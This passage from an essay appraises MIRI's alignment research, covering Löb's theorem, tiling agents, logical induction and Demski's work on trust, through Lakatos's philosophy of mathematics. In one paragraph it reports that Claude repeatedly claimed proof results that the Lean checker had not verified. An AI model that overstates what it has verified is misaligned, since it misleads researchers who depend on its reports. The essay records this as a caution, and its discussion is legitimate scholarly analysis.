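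Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, illustrates the difficulty with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played at that level themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could justifiably conclude that it was trying to win. An agent would have to reason about its successor in the same way. It cannot predict that its successor will take a particular action and then check that the action is safe, so its reasoning has to cover every action the successor might take.

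Defenders of MIRI's approach argued that even rare mistakes, which are tolerable in a chess program, would be unacceptable in a self-improving AI because it might change itself a very large number of times. If it made a billion changes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the probability of at least one corrupting them would be about 63 per cent. The work therefore started from mathematical proof, which seemed the only way to be confident enough.

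### Löb's theorem and the tiling problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff took up the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted an agent that would approve building a very similar agent with the same goals, which could approve another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent in this setting trusts later agents if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

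Suppose that an agent acts only when it has proved, in some mathematical theory T, that the action will achieve its goal. T might be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, together with a description of the agent's surroundings. The agent considers building a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves the goal.
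2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, any action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

The agent can establish the first premise by reading the successor's code. T cannot prove the second premise, although it seems harmless because the agent already relies on T for everything it does.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose T proves, of some statement φ, that if φ is provable in T then φ is true. Löb showed that T must then prove φ itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction: a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

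1. Assume that T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ is not provable in T.
3. If φ is not provable in T, then adding "not φ" to T produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent.
5. Since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

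The agent can therefore vouch for its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check every action in advance and would gain nothing from the successor's greater ability. Adding an axiom that says everything provable in the theory, with this axiom included, is true would not help, because by Löb's theorem the new theory would prove every statement and the agent would approve any action.

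The agent can partly escape this problem by giving its successor a weaker theory that T can prove reliable. The successor must then give its own successor a still weaker theory. An agent that starts a hundred levels up can approve a hundred generations, but each can prove less than the one before, although the goal was self-improvement.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had thus turned a vague worry into a precise difficulty. In Lakatos's terms, the next question is whether it matters to anyone else. Löb's theorem is used outside this work. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of it for reasoners with limited time to prove that certain programs able to read each other's code will cooperate. The tiling problem has attracted less outside interest. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) deals with limits on checking an agent's proposed changes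 to itself, and cites the tiling draft as work on a related obstacle. Its own results come from a different theorem about self-reference. It concludes that better proxies for what one wants to verify cannot close the gap, so one has to restrict the setting, for example to a finite list of proposed changes. This result supports MIRI's view that self-reference creates a real difficulty, although it owes little to MIRI's mathematics.

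Engineers who build self-improving systems have met a related problem in practice. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems kept the versions that scored best on a programming benchmark, assuming that these would also produce the best descendants. Wang and colleagues find that a version's score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself further. They use a better measurement and do not attempt a proof, and they are concerned with ability, not with whether goals survive. But they still need to judge a successor before seeing what it will do.

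A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* questions whether alignment researchers need to solve the Löbian problem. The commenter would prefer to assume that some part of the learning algorithm never changes, while what it learns can become very powerful. Such an agent does not have to approve a replacement for its own foundations, so the obstacle might not arise. The commenter accepts that the harder problem matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. How central the tiling problem is therefore depends on how AI will develop, and researchers cannot settle that with a theorem.

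### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Human mathematicians trust their future reasoning without first proving that it is sound. They expect to know more next year than they do now, and they are usually right. This suggests that an agent could consider its successor's conclusions very likely to be true without a proof. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but does not directly rule this out.

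An agent that cannot run its successor's program to the end is also uncertain what the program will output, even if it has read every line of the code. This ignorance of a mathematical fact is the logical uncertainty on MIRI's list, and only more computation can remove it. Demski now thinks "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a consequence to be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory therefore describes only reasoners who already know all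 of mathematics, an assumption called logical omniscience.

This problem is older than MIRI. The statistician I. J. Good recognised it in 1950. Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking wrote about it in 1967, and Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would take account of the effort that thinking takes. Mathematicians run into the problem whenever they judge how plausible a conjecture is. For example, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, people had some reason to be more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two, but they could not use probability theory to work out how much more.

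The step to logical uncertainty passes Lakatos's test easily, because the problem occupied statisticians and philosophers more than forty years before MIRI took it up and so cannot matter only to MIRI. But a solution would supply only one of the things the original question requires. An agent with perfectly reasonable beliefs about its successor's calculations would still need a way to decide whether to build that successor.

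### The logical induction criterion

Nobody had agreed on what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted a good reasoner to have. They then proposed a single criterion that would imply many of them. It is based on the Dutch book argument, an old argument for the laws of probability, which says that a person whose beliefs break those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The new criterion is weaker, requiring only that a reasoner with limited time avoid losing to bettors whose time is also limited.

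The definition treats the reasoner as a stock market:

1. Each sentence of a formal language has a price between 0 and 1 dollar on each day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence.
2. A separate process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published everything that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters.
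3. A trader is a rule that produces buying and selling orders each day. The trader can respond to prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot produce a sudden jump in its orders.
4. Only efficient traders count. The time a trader takes to work out its strategy for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This is what computer scientists call polynomial time.
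5. Each day one works out the value of a trader's cash and shares in every way of assigning truth and falsehood to sentences that is still compatible with the published theorems. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

A market that no efficient trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

To see how the fifth step works, suppose the price of a theorem stays at 50 cents forever, its proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day.

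| Day | Spent so far | Lowest possible net worth | Highest possible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 (proof appears) | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. If the proof never appeared and nothing else settled the question, the possible loss would grow by 50 cents a day, and the trader would not exploit the market.

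Traders can also profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose one sentence costs 20 cents and another 30 cents, and someone then proves that at least one of them is true. A trader who bought ten shares in each has spent $5 for a portfolio that must be worth at least $10. Such traders push the prices of related sentences toward consistency, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

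The continuity rule deals with self-reference. One self-referential sentence is "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share in it is worth a dollar; otherwise, the sentence is false and the share is worthless. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. A continuous trader has to move smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises, so at some price it does neither.

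Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. The program lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and merges them into one large trader that holds a fixed fraction of each one's shares. On day n it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1, the large trader can never make more than a dollar in total. This means no efficient trader can exploit the market. If one could, the large trader could too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's shares and the budgets limit what the others can lose.

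### What a logical inductor learns, and when

One of the main theorems is that if a fast program lists only provable sentences, the logical inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if the proofs get so long that the nth one will take an astronomically long time to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received streams of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it. If a sequence has no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the inductor instead learns how often its sentences are true. For example, it gives a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit of π being a 7, provided those digits really are hard to predict.

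The theorem closest to the original question is about self-trust. Roughly, on the condition that the inductor will later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, its current probability for the statement is at least about 95 per cent, even if it otherwise considers the statement unlikely. The inductor therefore expects to have good reasons for any such change in its probabilities. The theorem blurs the threshold slightly to handle self-referential sentences.

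None of this contradicts Löb's theorem. The inductor learns to expect that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length one can compute, but its probability that arithmetic is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The same is true of any correct universal law that the axioms cannot prove. Carnap's formula gave such laws probability zero and Hintikka's approach let their probability approach 1, so the logical inductor falls between the two. In 1964 Haim Gaifman asked for a reasoner that becomes certain of a universal law as it sees more and more instances, but no computable reasoner can do this and also have fully consistent beliefs in the limit.

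According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the algorithm achieves twelve of the seventeen properties. They designed it for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derived the other ten. Other people had proposed those properties for their own reasons, which is good evidence that the criterion does more than restate what its designers wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that readers may disagree about properties the algorithm achieves only slowly or in the limit.

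That concession matters a lot for the successor problem. The theorems describe what happens eventually, and no computable rule can give, for every theorem, how long it will take for its probability to rise above a chosen level. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, in parallel, for a missed deadline, and no program can decide this in general. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe the algorithm's run time as "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. They compare their work with Solomonoff's theory, which is also impractical, but whose basic idea, a weighted mixture of experts, appears in many working machine learning methods.

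*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also objects that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs. People who want to predict a real system's behaviour would need both. With a theory that provided them, they could skip any experiment whose outcome it already predicted.

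These limits are hard to reconcile with the original reason for demanding proof. An agent that may change itself a billion times needs a tiny error rate from the first change onward. Logical induction guarantees that errors eventually shrink, but that alone does not give an error rate for any particular day.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor forms beliefs but does not choose actions. It cannot even decide which mathematical question to think about next. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem.

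Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory of choice for agents that are not logically omniscient. They argue that assuming omniscience is unrealistic and, worse, can lead to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent, as in games, where each player tries to predict the others. In their theory, a hypothesis consists of recommended choices and promised rewards. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that reliably lead to the high rewards promised.

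Two of the three authors were at Carnegie Mellon University, not MIRI, and their theory addresses a question that economists and game theorists also ask. They prove a "folk theorem", a result about the range of outcomes that players can settle into when they interact repeatedly. This is some evidence that the line of work remained productive after 2016, and in a field where researchers can judge it without caring about alignment.

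The theory helps less with the successor problem than its subject suggests. It replaces omniscience with learning from repeated trials, which works for choices that recur. But an agent has to trust a successor before it has any experience of running it. If the agent tests the hypothesis "build this successor" and finds the promise broken, it may not get another chance, because the successor is already running.

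### The return to trust

Demski reports in *Seeking Collaborators* "a limited tiling result" for decision-making based on logical induction, which he hopes to improve significantly. LessWrong's list of posts about tiling includes "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Somebody had therefore tried to apply logical induction to the earlier problem of tiling, and had only partly succeeded.

The self-trust that Garrabrant and colleagues proved falls short of tiling because it concerns the inductor's own later beliefs, while a successor may be a different program with different goals. The result also does not establish whether the agent would choose to build the successor. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and co-authors, explains why researchers cannot simply add the missing parts one at a time. A desirable property generally does not pass from agent to successor by itself, because the argument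 that it will pass relies on other features of the agent, which must also persist. Researchers therefore need to study whole agent designs. Demski drafted the paper in 2024 and, according to his *Understanding Trust project update*, continued the work with four mentees in 2025.

The result in *Understanding Trust* also brings back some of the idealisation that logical induction was meant to remove. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an apparently unreviewed note on a personal website, proposes a repair. According to the note, the original proof assumes that the agent makes no mistake about which choice its future self will judge best. If the agent can instead make a small error, that error carries through to the conclusion without growing. The agent might then prefer to modify itself, but only when the apparent gain is no bigger than the error. This would be useful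 if it holds up, but the note says it does not yet produce tiling, because the error would still have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and do so for all possible modifications at once. The theorems about logical inductors cover sequences of sentences that a fast program can list, so this uniformity requirement looks like a substantial gap.

By 2026 Demski had changed the question somewhat. *Abram Demski*, a page advertising his research stream at the mentoring programme MATS, describes two logical inductors, one representing humanity's scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI. The problem is to say when the first should trust the second. In the tiling draft a machine had to decide whom to trust, whereas now people do. This is closer to what most people would mean by a safety question, and it no longer requires the two parties to be nearly identical.

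Demski's 2026 post *what comes with cheap math* describes his work on this with Anson Berns. They start from a philosophical account of when one person should defer to another's opinions and translate it into logical induction. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, does much of the mathematics and writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. When he published the post, Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems, and he had several times found large gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified. He asks readers to treat the material with caution, and it is too early to count any of it as a success.

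His list of what the model leaves out is more informative. The model uses a simple decision theory that he regards as naive, and it ignores self-fulfilling predictions. It covers only the problem of specifying a good objective for an AI, not whether training would produce a system that pursues it. On the MATS page he writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

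### An old problem solved, or a substitute

A defender of the programme can point out that logical induction answers a question that Good raised in 1950 and meets formal requirements that Savage set out in 1967. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of the paper, even takes its title from the old problem. On this reading, MIRI's interest in self-improving AI led its researchers to a result of general value, one that even someone who thinks AI will never improve itself could find worth having.

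A critic can reply that MIRI set out to learn how an agent could trust a successor, not to solve Good's problem. Ten years after *Logical Induction*, the people closest to the work still describe the question of trusting a successor as open. *Logical Induction* showed how a reasoner can come to trust its own beliefs in the limit, but gave no computable estimate of how long that takes. The critic may also suspect that the researchers chose logical uncertainty partly because mathematicians could make progress on it.

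These readings differ mainly over what the original problem was. The dispute over Carnap suggests taking it from what the founders wrote, but then the answer depends on which document one uses. The 2013 tiling draft is about successors. The later agenda lists logical uncertainty as a problem in its own right, so by that standard logical induction partly solves a problem MIRI had promised to work on.

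Lakatos's charge of a degenerating problem-shift fits neither case well. Logical uncertainty interests more people than the Löbian obstacle does, and Demski keeps a public list of the problems that remain. But the critic is right that the original problem is still unsolved. Newton took his result on how balls attract each other back to his model of the planets. Nobody has published the equivalent here, which would be a proof that an agent that makes decisions with a logical inductor will approve a more capable successor when it should and refuse one when it should not, with a known bound on how often it errs.

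## Whether the criterion applies to mathematics

Logical induction is a body of theorems, and no observation can show that a correctly proved theorem is false. Halley's prediction about his comet could have failed, so the comet's return on time was evidence for Newton's theory. Garrabrant and colleagues established their theorems by proof, without any such test. If Lakatos's criterion is to apply to mathematics, the novel facts and anomalies must come from something other than observation.

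Lakatos worked on mathematics before he turned to physics. After leaving Hungary in 1956, he wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge on mathematical discovery. Part of it became *Proofs and Refutations*, published in 1976, after his death. The book is mostly about anomalies, and it examines what a counterexample does to a proof and how mathematicians should respond. Lakatos had not yet developed the idea of a research programme, so the book has no criterion for telling a progressive programme from a degenerating one, though other philosophers have tried to supply one.

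### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

*Proofs and Refutations* is a dialogue in which a teacher and pupils discuss Leonhard Euler's conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher presents a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

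1. Imagine that the polyhedron is an empty shell of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Since one face has gone, it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the sum again stays the same.
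4. For the last remaining triangle, the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil points out that one could remove a triangle from the middle of the network. This takes away a face but no edges or corners, so the third step is wrong as it stands, although the formula is still true of the cube. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains Lakatos's terms for such cases. A *local* counterexample conflicts with a step of the proof, and a *global* one with the conjecture. The middle triangle is only a local counterexample, and the teacher can deal with it by removing triangles from the outside of the network in a suitable order.

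Another pupil then describes a solid cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. Its boundary consists of two cubes that do not touch, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A pupil called Gamma insists, as a strict follower of Popper would, that the teacher must now scrap the conjecture. In the exchange that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, the teacher declines, saying, "Columbus did not reach India but he discovered something quite interesting." The teacher regards a proof as a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, and he thinks it can be valuable even if it fails to prove the conjecture.

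One pupil denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron. He defines a polyhedron as a single surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, each of which obeys the formula. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. But two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular bases) that share an edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, so the pupil needs another definition to exclude them, and more counterexamples follow. He can protect the formula this way indefinitely, but he will never find out why the hollow cube is different.

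A more honest response is *exception-barring*, which means accepting the counterexample and restricting the formula to a safe class. The usual choice is convex polyhedra, which have no dents, holes or tunnels. This restriction is too narrow because it excludes some polyhedra that satisfy the formula. For example, a cube with one face replaced by a pyramid-shaped dent is not convex, but its sum is still 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. The restriction also doesn't explain why the formula fails for the exceptions.

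Lakatos preferred *lemma-incorporation*, in which a mathematician finds the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and makes that step a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube fails at the first step, because cutting a face out of the outer cube leaves the inner cube complete, and the inner cube cannot be stretched flat. The theorem then covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after a face is cut out, which include the dented cube but not the hollow one. A small cube glued to the middle of a larger cube's face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It fails at the second step, because the larger cube now has a ring-shaped face that a single diagonal does not divide, so this step supplies a further condition. The result is a better theorem and new concepts, such as that of a surface that can be flattened in this way. Lakatos called them *proof-generated concepts*, because people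 arrived at them by analysing a proof and would have had little reason to define them beforehand.

The hollow cube no longer contradicts the theorem, since it does not meet the conditions. Currie notes that it can still be useful as a sign of how little the theorem covers. Lakatos called such an object a heuristic counterexample. A mathematician can use it by asking what property it lacks and then looking for a more general formula, perhaps with a new quantity that is zero in the original cases. For polyhedra whose faces have no holes, V − E + F equals twice the number of separate surfaces minus twice the number of tunnels, and this formula covers the objects that first looked like refutations. A picture frame has one surface and one tunnel, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The hollow cube has two surfaces and no tunnels, which gives 4.

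### Does mathematics usually grow like this?

Lakatos had at least one other good example besides Euler's formula, which critics have called a special case. It comes from the study of continuous functions, whose graphs, roughly speaking, have no jumps. Cauchy had offered a proof that if the terms of a convergent series are continuous, their sum is continuous too. Niels Henrik Abel noted an exception, the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …. Every term is a smooth wave, but the graph of the sum is a row of slanting straight lines with jumps between them.

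According to Lakatos, Abel responded with exception-barring. He recommended stating such theorems only for functions that can be written as power series (sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on), which excluded many functions for which Cauchy's theorem holds. In 1847 the German mathematician Seidel found an unstated assumption in Cauchy's proof, now called uniform convergence. Roughly, the series must approach its sum at a comparable rate everywhere, and Abel's series converges extremely slowly near the jumps.

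*Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (Shaffer, 2015) reproduces Lakatos's list of the stages of discovery. In one of the later stages, mathematicians check whether the new concept also occurs in proofs of other theorems. Uniform convergence does, for example in the usual proofs about when one may integrate a series term by term. This is the closest thing in *Proofs and Refutations* to a successful novel prediction, because a concept defined to repair one proof turns out to be needed in other proofs.

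Lakatos later revised his account of Cauchy's theorem. He argued that Cauchy used a different theory of the number line, which included infinitely small quantities, and that within that theory the theorem was true and Abel's series was not a counterexample. On this view, whether an object refutes a theorem can depend on the programme one works in.

Lemma-incorporation can also go wrong. Larvor, in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, warns that a mathematician who turns every difficulty into an extra condition ends up with a trivial theorem. In the extreme case, one proves that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2. There is also no rule for when to stop extending a concept to new objects. Currie suggests that an extension is worthwhile if it leads to interesting new conjectures, but admits that this answer is hardly satisfactory.

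Larvor adds that refutations are almost non-existent in twentieth-century mathematics. He reports a study by Mary Leng, who attended a research seminar in Toronto in 1998 to see whether Lakatos's patterns occurred there. The mathematician running it added conditions to his theorem, but not in response to a counterexample. He was temporarily assuming lemmas he had not yet proved so that he could continue with the main argument. Lakatos's vocabulary fits parts of modern mathematics loosely at best. It may fit agent theory better, because researchers there are still arguing about definitions.

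### What could refute an axiom

A counterexample can refute a conjecture, but it is less obvious what could refute a set of axioms, since mathematicians seem able to choose them freely. Lakatos took up this question in *A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics?*, a paper he submitted in 1967.

Lakatos distinguished two ways a theory can be structured. In a *Euclidean* theory, truth passes from the axioms to the theorems. In a *quasi-empirical* theory, the important inference runs from the theorems back to the axioms. If a theorem is false, at least one axiom must be false too, and we can claim at most that the axioms explain the theorems and have so far survived criticism. He thought mathematics is quasi-empirical. As Shaffer explains, this does not make it an empirical science, because the statements that could refute a mathematical theory, its *potential falsifiers*,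 are not reports of observations.

The most obvious potential falsifier of a formal theory is a contradiction within it. Lakatos also described a second kind, which he called a *heuristic falsifier*. People usually devise a formal theory to make some informal mathematics precise. If one of the theory's theorems contradicts a result they had already established informally, that informal result is a heuristic falsifier of the theory.

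His example came from arithmetic, and Gödel's second theorem gives a simple case of the same kind. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so one can add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction. It also proves, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not. The theory is consistent, yet no mathematician would accept it as a description of the whole numbers.

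Heuristic falsifiers are only as reliable as the informal mathematics behind them. Mathematicians once assumed that every condition defines a set, until they derived contradictions from it. Lakatos noted the argument that, since then, nobody can appeal to informal facts about sets to test an axiom. But he thought mathematicians could probably test conjectures about very large sets against results in more elementary branches of mathematics.

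Teun Koetsier argued in a 1991 book on Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics that Lakatos never said precisely what the potential falsifiers in mathematics are. According to Koetsier, Lakatos failed to find a mathematical counterpart to the observation report and switched to comparing theories by how much they explain. Shaffer replies that Lakatos had already identified the falsifiers in *Proofs and Refutations* as imaginary objects, such as the hollow cube, that mathematicians examine in thought experiments.

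Shaffer's reply works where people agree that the object falls under the concept, because then they only have to count its corners. But the pupil who bars monsters accepts that the sum is 4 and denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, which counting cannot settle. Koetsier's objection therefore still has some force where a definition is in dispute. It also suggests basing the criterion more on what a theory achieves than on what would refute it.

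### Hallett's criterion

Michael Hallett examined mathematical research programmes in a two-part article, *Towards a Theory of Mathematical Research Programmes* (1979). *Lakatos's Methodology and its Application to Logic Research Programs* (Molick, 2026) summarizes the two traditions that Hallett compared. John von Neumann, representing the first, warned that a branch of mathematics far from its empirical source is in danger of becoming art for art's sake, and that reviving it often takes fresh ideas from outside. David Hilbert, representing the second, wrote in 1926 that the decisive test of a new theory is whether it solves long-known problems that it was not expressly designed to solve. His example was Cantor's theory of infinite numbers, which had clarified old problems in analysis.

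Hallett sided with Hilbert, on the ground that many mathematical theories have developed well for long periods without any empirical inspiration. He adjusted the test to allow for a theory that provides only part of a solution, and for a problem that comes up after the theory does. As Molick states it, a new theory is progress over its predecessor if and only if mathematicians use it on at least one problem that meets three conditions:

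- The predecessor did not solve the problem.
- The problem is not of the new theory's own making.
- Nobody used the statement that solves the problem in constructing the new theory.

These conditions largely play the role that novelty plays in Lakatos's account of physics. The second is a more precise version of his earlier complaint against Carnap's programme. The third excludes solutions that people have put in by hand. For example, if someone defines a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F = 2, Euler's formula follows immediately, but only because it is part of the definition.

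The criterion is easy to meet, and Hallett himself regarded it as a minimal requirement. Solving a single problem is enough, however small the problem and however much effort the solution took. The conditions also do not specify which problems are of a theory's own making, and the example of Carnap's λ shows how hard that can be to decide.

Molick thinks Hallett's conditions are too strict for logic. Intuitionistic logic, for example, rejects the principle that every statement is either true or false, because L. E. J. Brouwer held that mathematicians should assert only what they can construct in the mind. A logic designed to avoid a disputed principle has the solution built into it, so it fails Hallett's third condition. Since this would rule out much of modern non-classical logic, Molick proposes a weaker test. A new logic must still help with a problem that the old one did not solve, but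 instead of meeting the last two conditions, it need only offer a new intuition about what the logical words mean.

Molick himself says that most non-classical logics pass the weaker test, so it rules out few of them. His history of intuitionistic logic also suggests that the original criterion is less harsh than he fears. He mentions the Curry–Howard correspondence, which connects proofs in intuitionistic logic with computer programs and made the logic useful in computer science. Brouwer presented many of his ideas in his 1907 thesis, before electronic computers existed, so he cannot have designed them with this use in mind. Intuitionistic logic does satisfy Hallett's conditions, but it took decades to do so, and anyone applying them in 1920 would have had to withhold judgement or reach the wrong verdict.

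### Corfield on axioms and judgement

Corfield (2002), in *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process*, thinks Lakatos misunderstood modern mathematics in two ways, one of which was to treat writing down axioms as the end of the creative process, after which "imagination is tied down to a poor recursive set of axioms". Corfield answers that axioms support a more refined kind of informal thinking. Mathematicians who agree on every axiom and accept each other's proofs still argue about which way to generalise a concept and whether a colleague has taken an idea too far.

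Currie's reading of Lakatos weakens this objection. In another essay, Lakatos said that formalising a theory may raise new informal questions about the formal theory itself. Löb's theorem is a good example, since nobody could have asked the question it answers before there were formal theories and a formal notion of provability. Lakatos seems to have seen this possibility but made little use of it.

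Corfield's other objection, which matters more for appraisal, is that Lakatos was mainly interested in knowledge that can be stated as theorems, and so overlooked mathematicians' judgements about whether they have the right concepts. A mathematician may say that a definition has the right level of generality, or that a line of research has been disappointing because it brought no new insight. Mathematicians give reasons for these judgements and use them to decide what to study.

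Larvor describes related work by the mathematician Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine that instantly determines whether any mathematical statement is true. Mathematicians would still want proofs, because proofs contain methods. Attempts to prove the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, have failed, but they led to sieve methods that mathematicians now use widely. Counting solved problems, as Hallett does, would miss some of these methods until someone used them to solve a problem.

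Corfield wants philosophers to study how mathematicians make these judgements in practice, and he offers no criterion of his own to replace Hallett's. He may be right that no formula could make these judgements, but outsiders would then have to rely on the people whose programme they are trying to appraise. Molick mentions that Graham Priest, a leading defender of a rival logic, used Lakatos's scheme in 1989 to argue that classical logic is degenerating.

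One of Corfield's examples suggests that physical theories can predict mathematical results, just as mathematics can help predict observations. He quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who wrote that quantum field theory had gained credibility by making correct mathematical predictions. The theory lacks rigorous foundations, so those predictions could have been wrong. A mathematical result can therefore serve as a novel fact when people predict it by one method and establish it by another.

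### True theorems about the wrong concept

None of these philosophers discusses agents, and applying their ideas to agent theory requires separating the truth of a theorem from the adequacy of a definition. A theorem about agents shows that whatever satisfies the definition has a certain property. The researcher who proves it usually also suggests that the definition captures what people mean by agency, choice or trust, and this can be wrong even when the proof is correct.

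In Demski's recent work on trust, a computer has checked proofs that Claude wrote for him. Such a check can establish that the theorems follow from the definitions, but no program can establish in the same way that the formal condition in those theorems is what people mean when they ask whether they should trust an AI.

Larvor helps explain how a definition can be mistaken. Although a concept is, strictly speaking, neither true nor false, a rich conception of something specific, such as justice in Plato's *Republic*, can be accurate or inaccurate. In agent theory, a formal definition of trust is a conception in this sense, because it is meant to match something people already recognise.

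Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a definition is adequate when the thing it should match is itself mathematical. In 1943 Gelfand and Neumark gave axioms for the structures now called C*-algebras, aiming to give an abstract description of certain families of operators that mathematicians already knew well. They proved that every structure satisfying the axioms is a copy of one of those families. Nobody can prove the equivalent for agency, because there is no agreed collection of agents to compare a definition with.

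Mathematics can still provide evidence, partly through heuristic falsifiers, which are correct theorems that show a definition has an unacceptable consequence. Two cases from MIRI's work fit Lakatos's description closely. In the first, a theorem shows that a perfect probabilistic reasoner must already know all of mathematics. Everyone accepts the theorem, and most people conclude that the definition does not describe reasonable belief for a reasoner with limited time. In the second, Löb's theorem implies that an agent that trusts only what it can prove sound cannot in general trust a faster agent that reasons exactly as it does. The theorem is again correct, so the definition of trust needs revising.

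These falsifiers are weaker than the ones in arithmetic, because people disagree about agents more than they do about small whole numbers. If a definition counts a thermostat as an agent, one researcher will see a refutation, another will welcome the thermostat as a very simple agent, and a third will add a clause to exclude it. This is the same kind of dispute as the one about the hollow cube, but it is harder to settle because there is not yet a proof researchers can check to see which differences matter. How researchers repair a definition after such a case is therefore at least as informative as the case itself.

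Better evidence comes from agreement between definitions that people reached independently. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computability in different terms, and Turing proved that the same functions are computable under both definitions. This did not prove that either definition matched the informal idea, but it was evidence that they did, because independent definitions are unlikely to agree by accident. A definition of agency would have similar support if researchers in several unconnected lines of work arrived at it.

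Whether a definition is adequate also depends on its purpose. Solomonoff's theory may describe ideal prediction well but be a poor guide to what a real machine will do. Alignment researchers need definitions that apply to the systems people build, so observation can count against a definition if someone uses it to make a false claim about a trained system.

### What carries over

The hard core, the protective belt and the positive heuristic need no adjustment, since they describe how people organise research of any kind. The parts of the criterion that depend on observation need substitutes:

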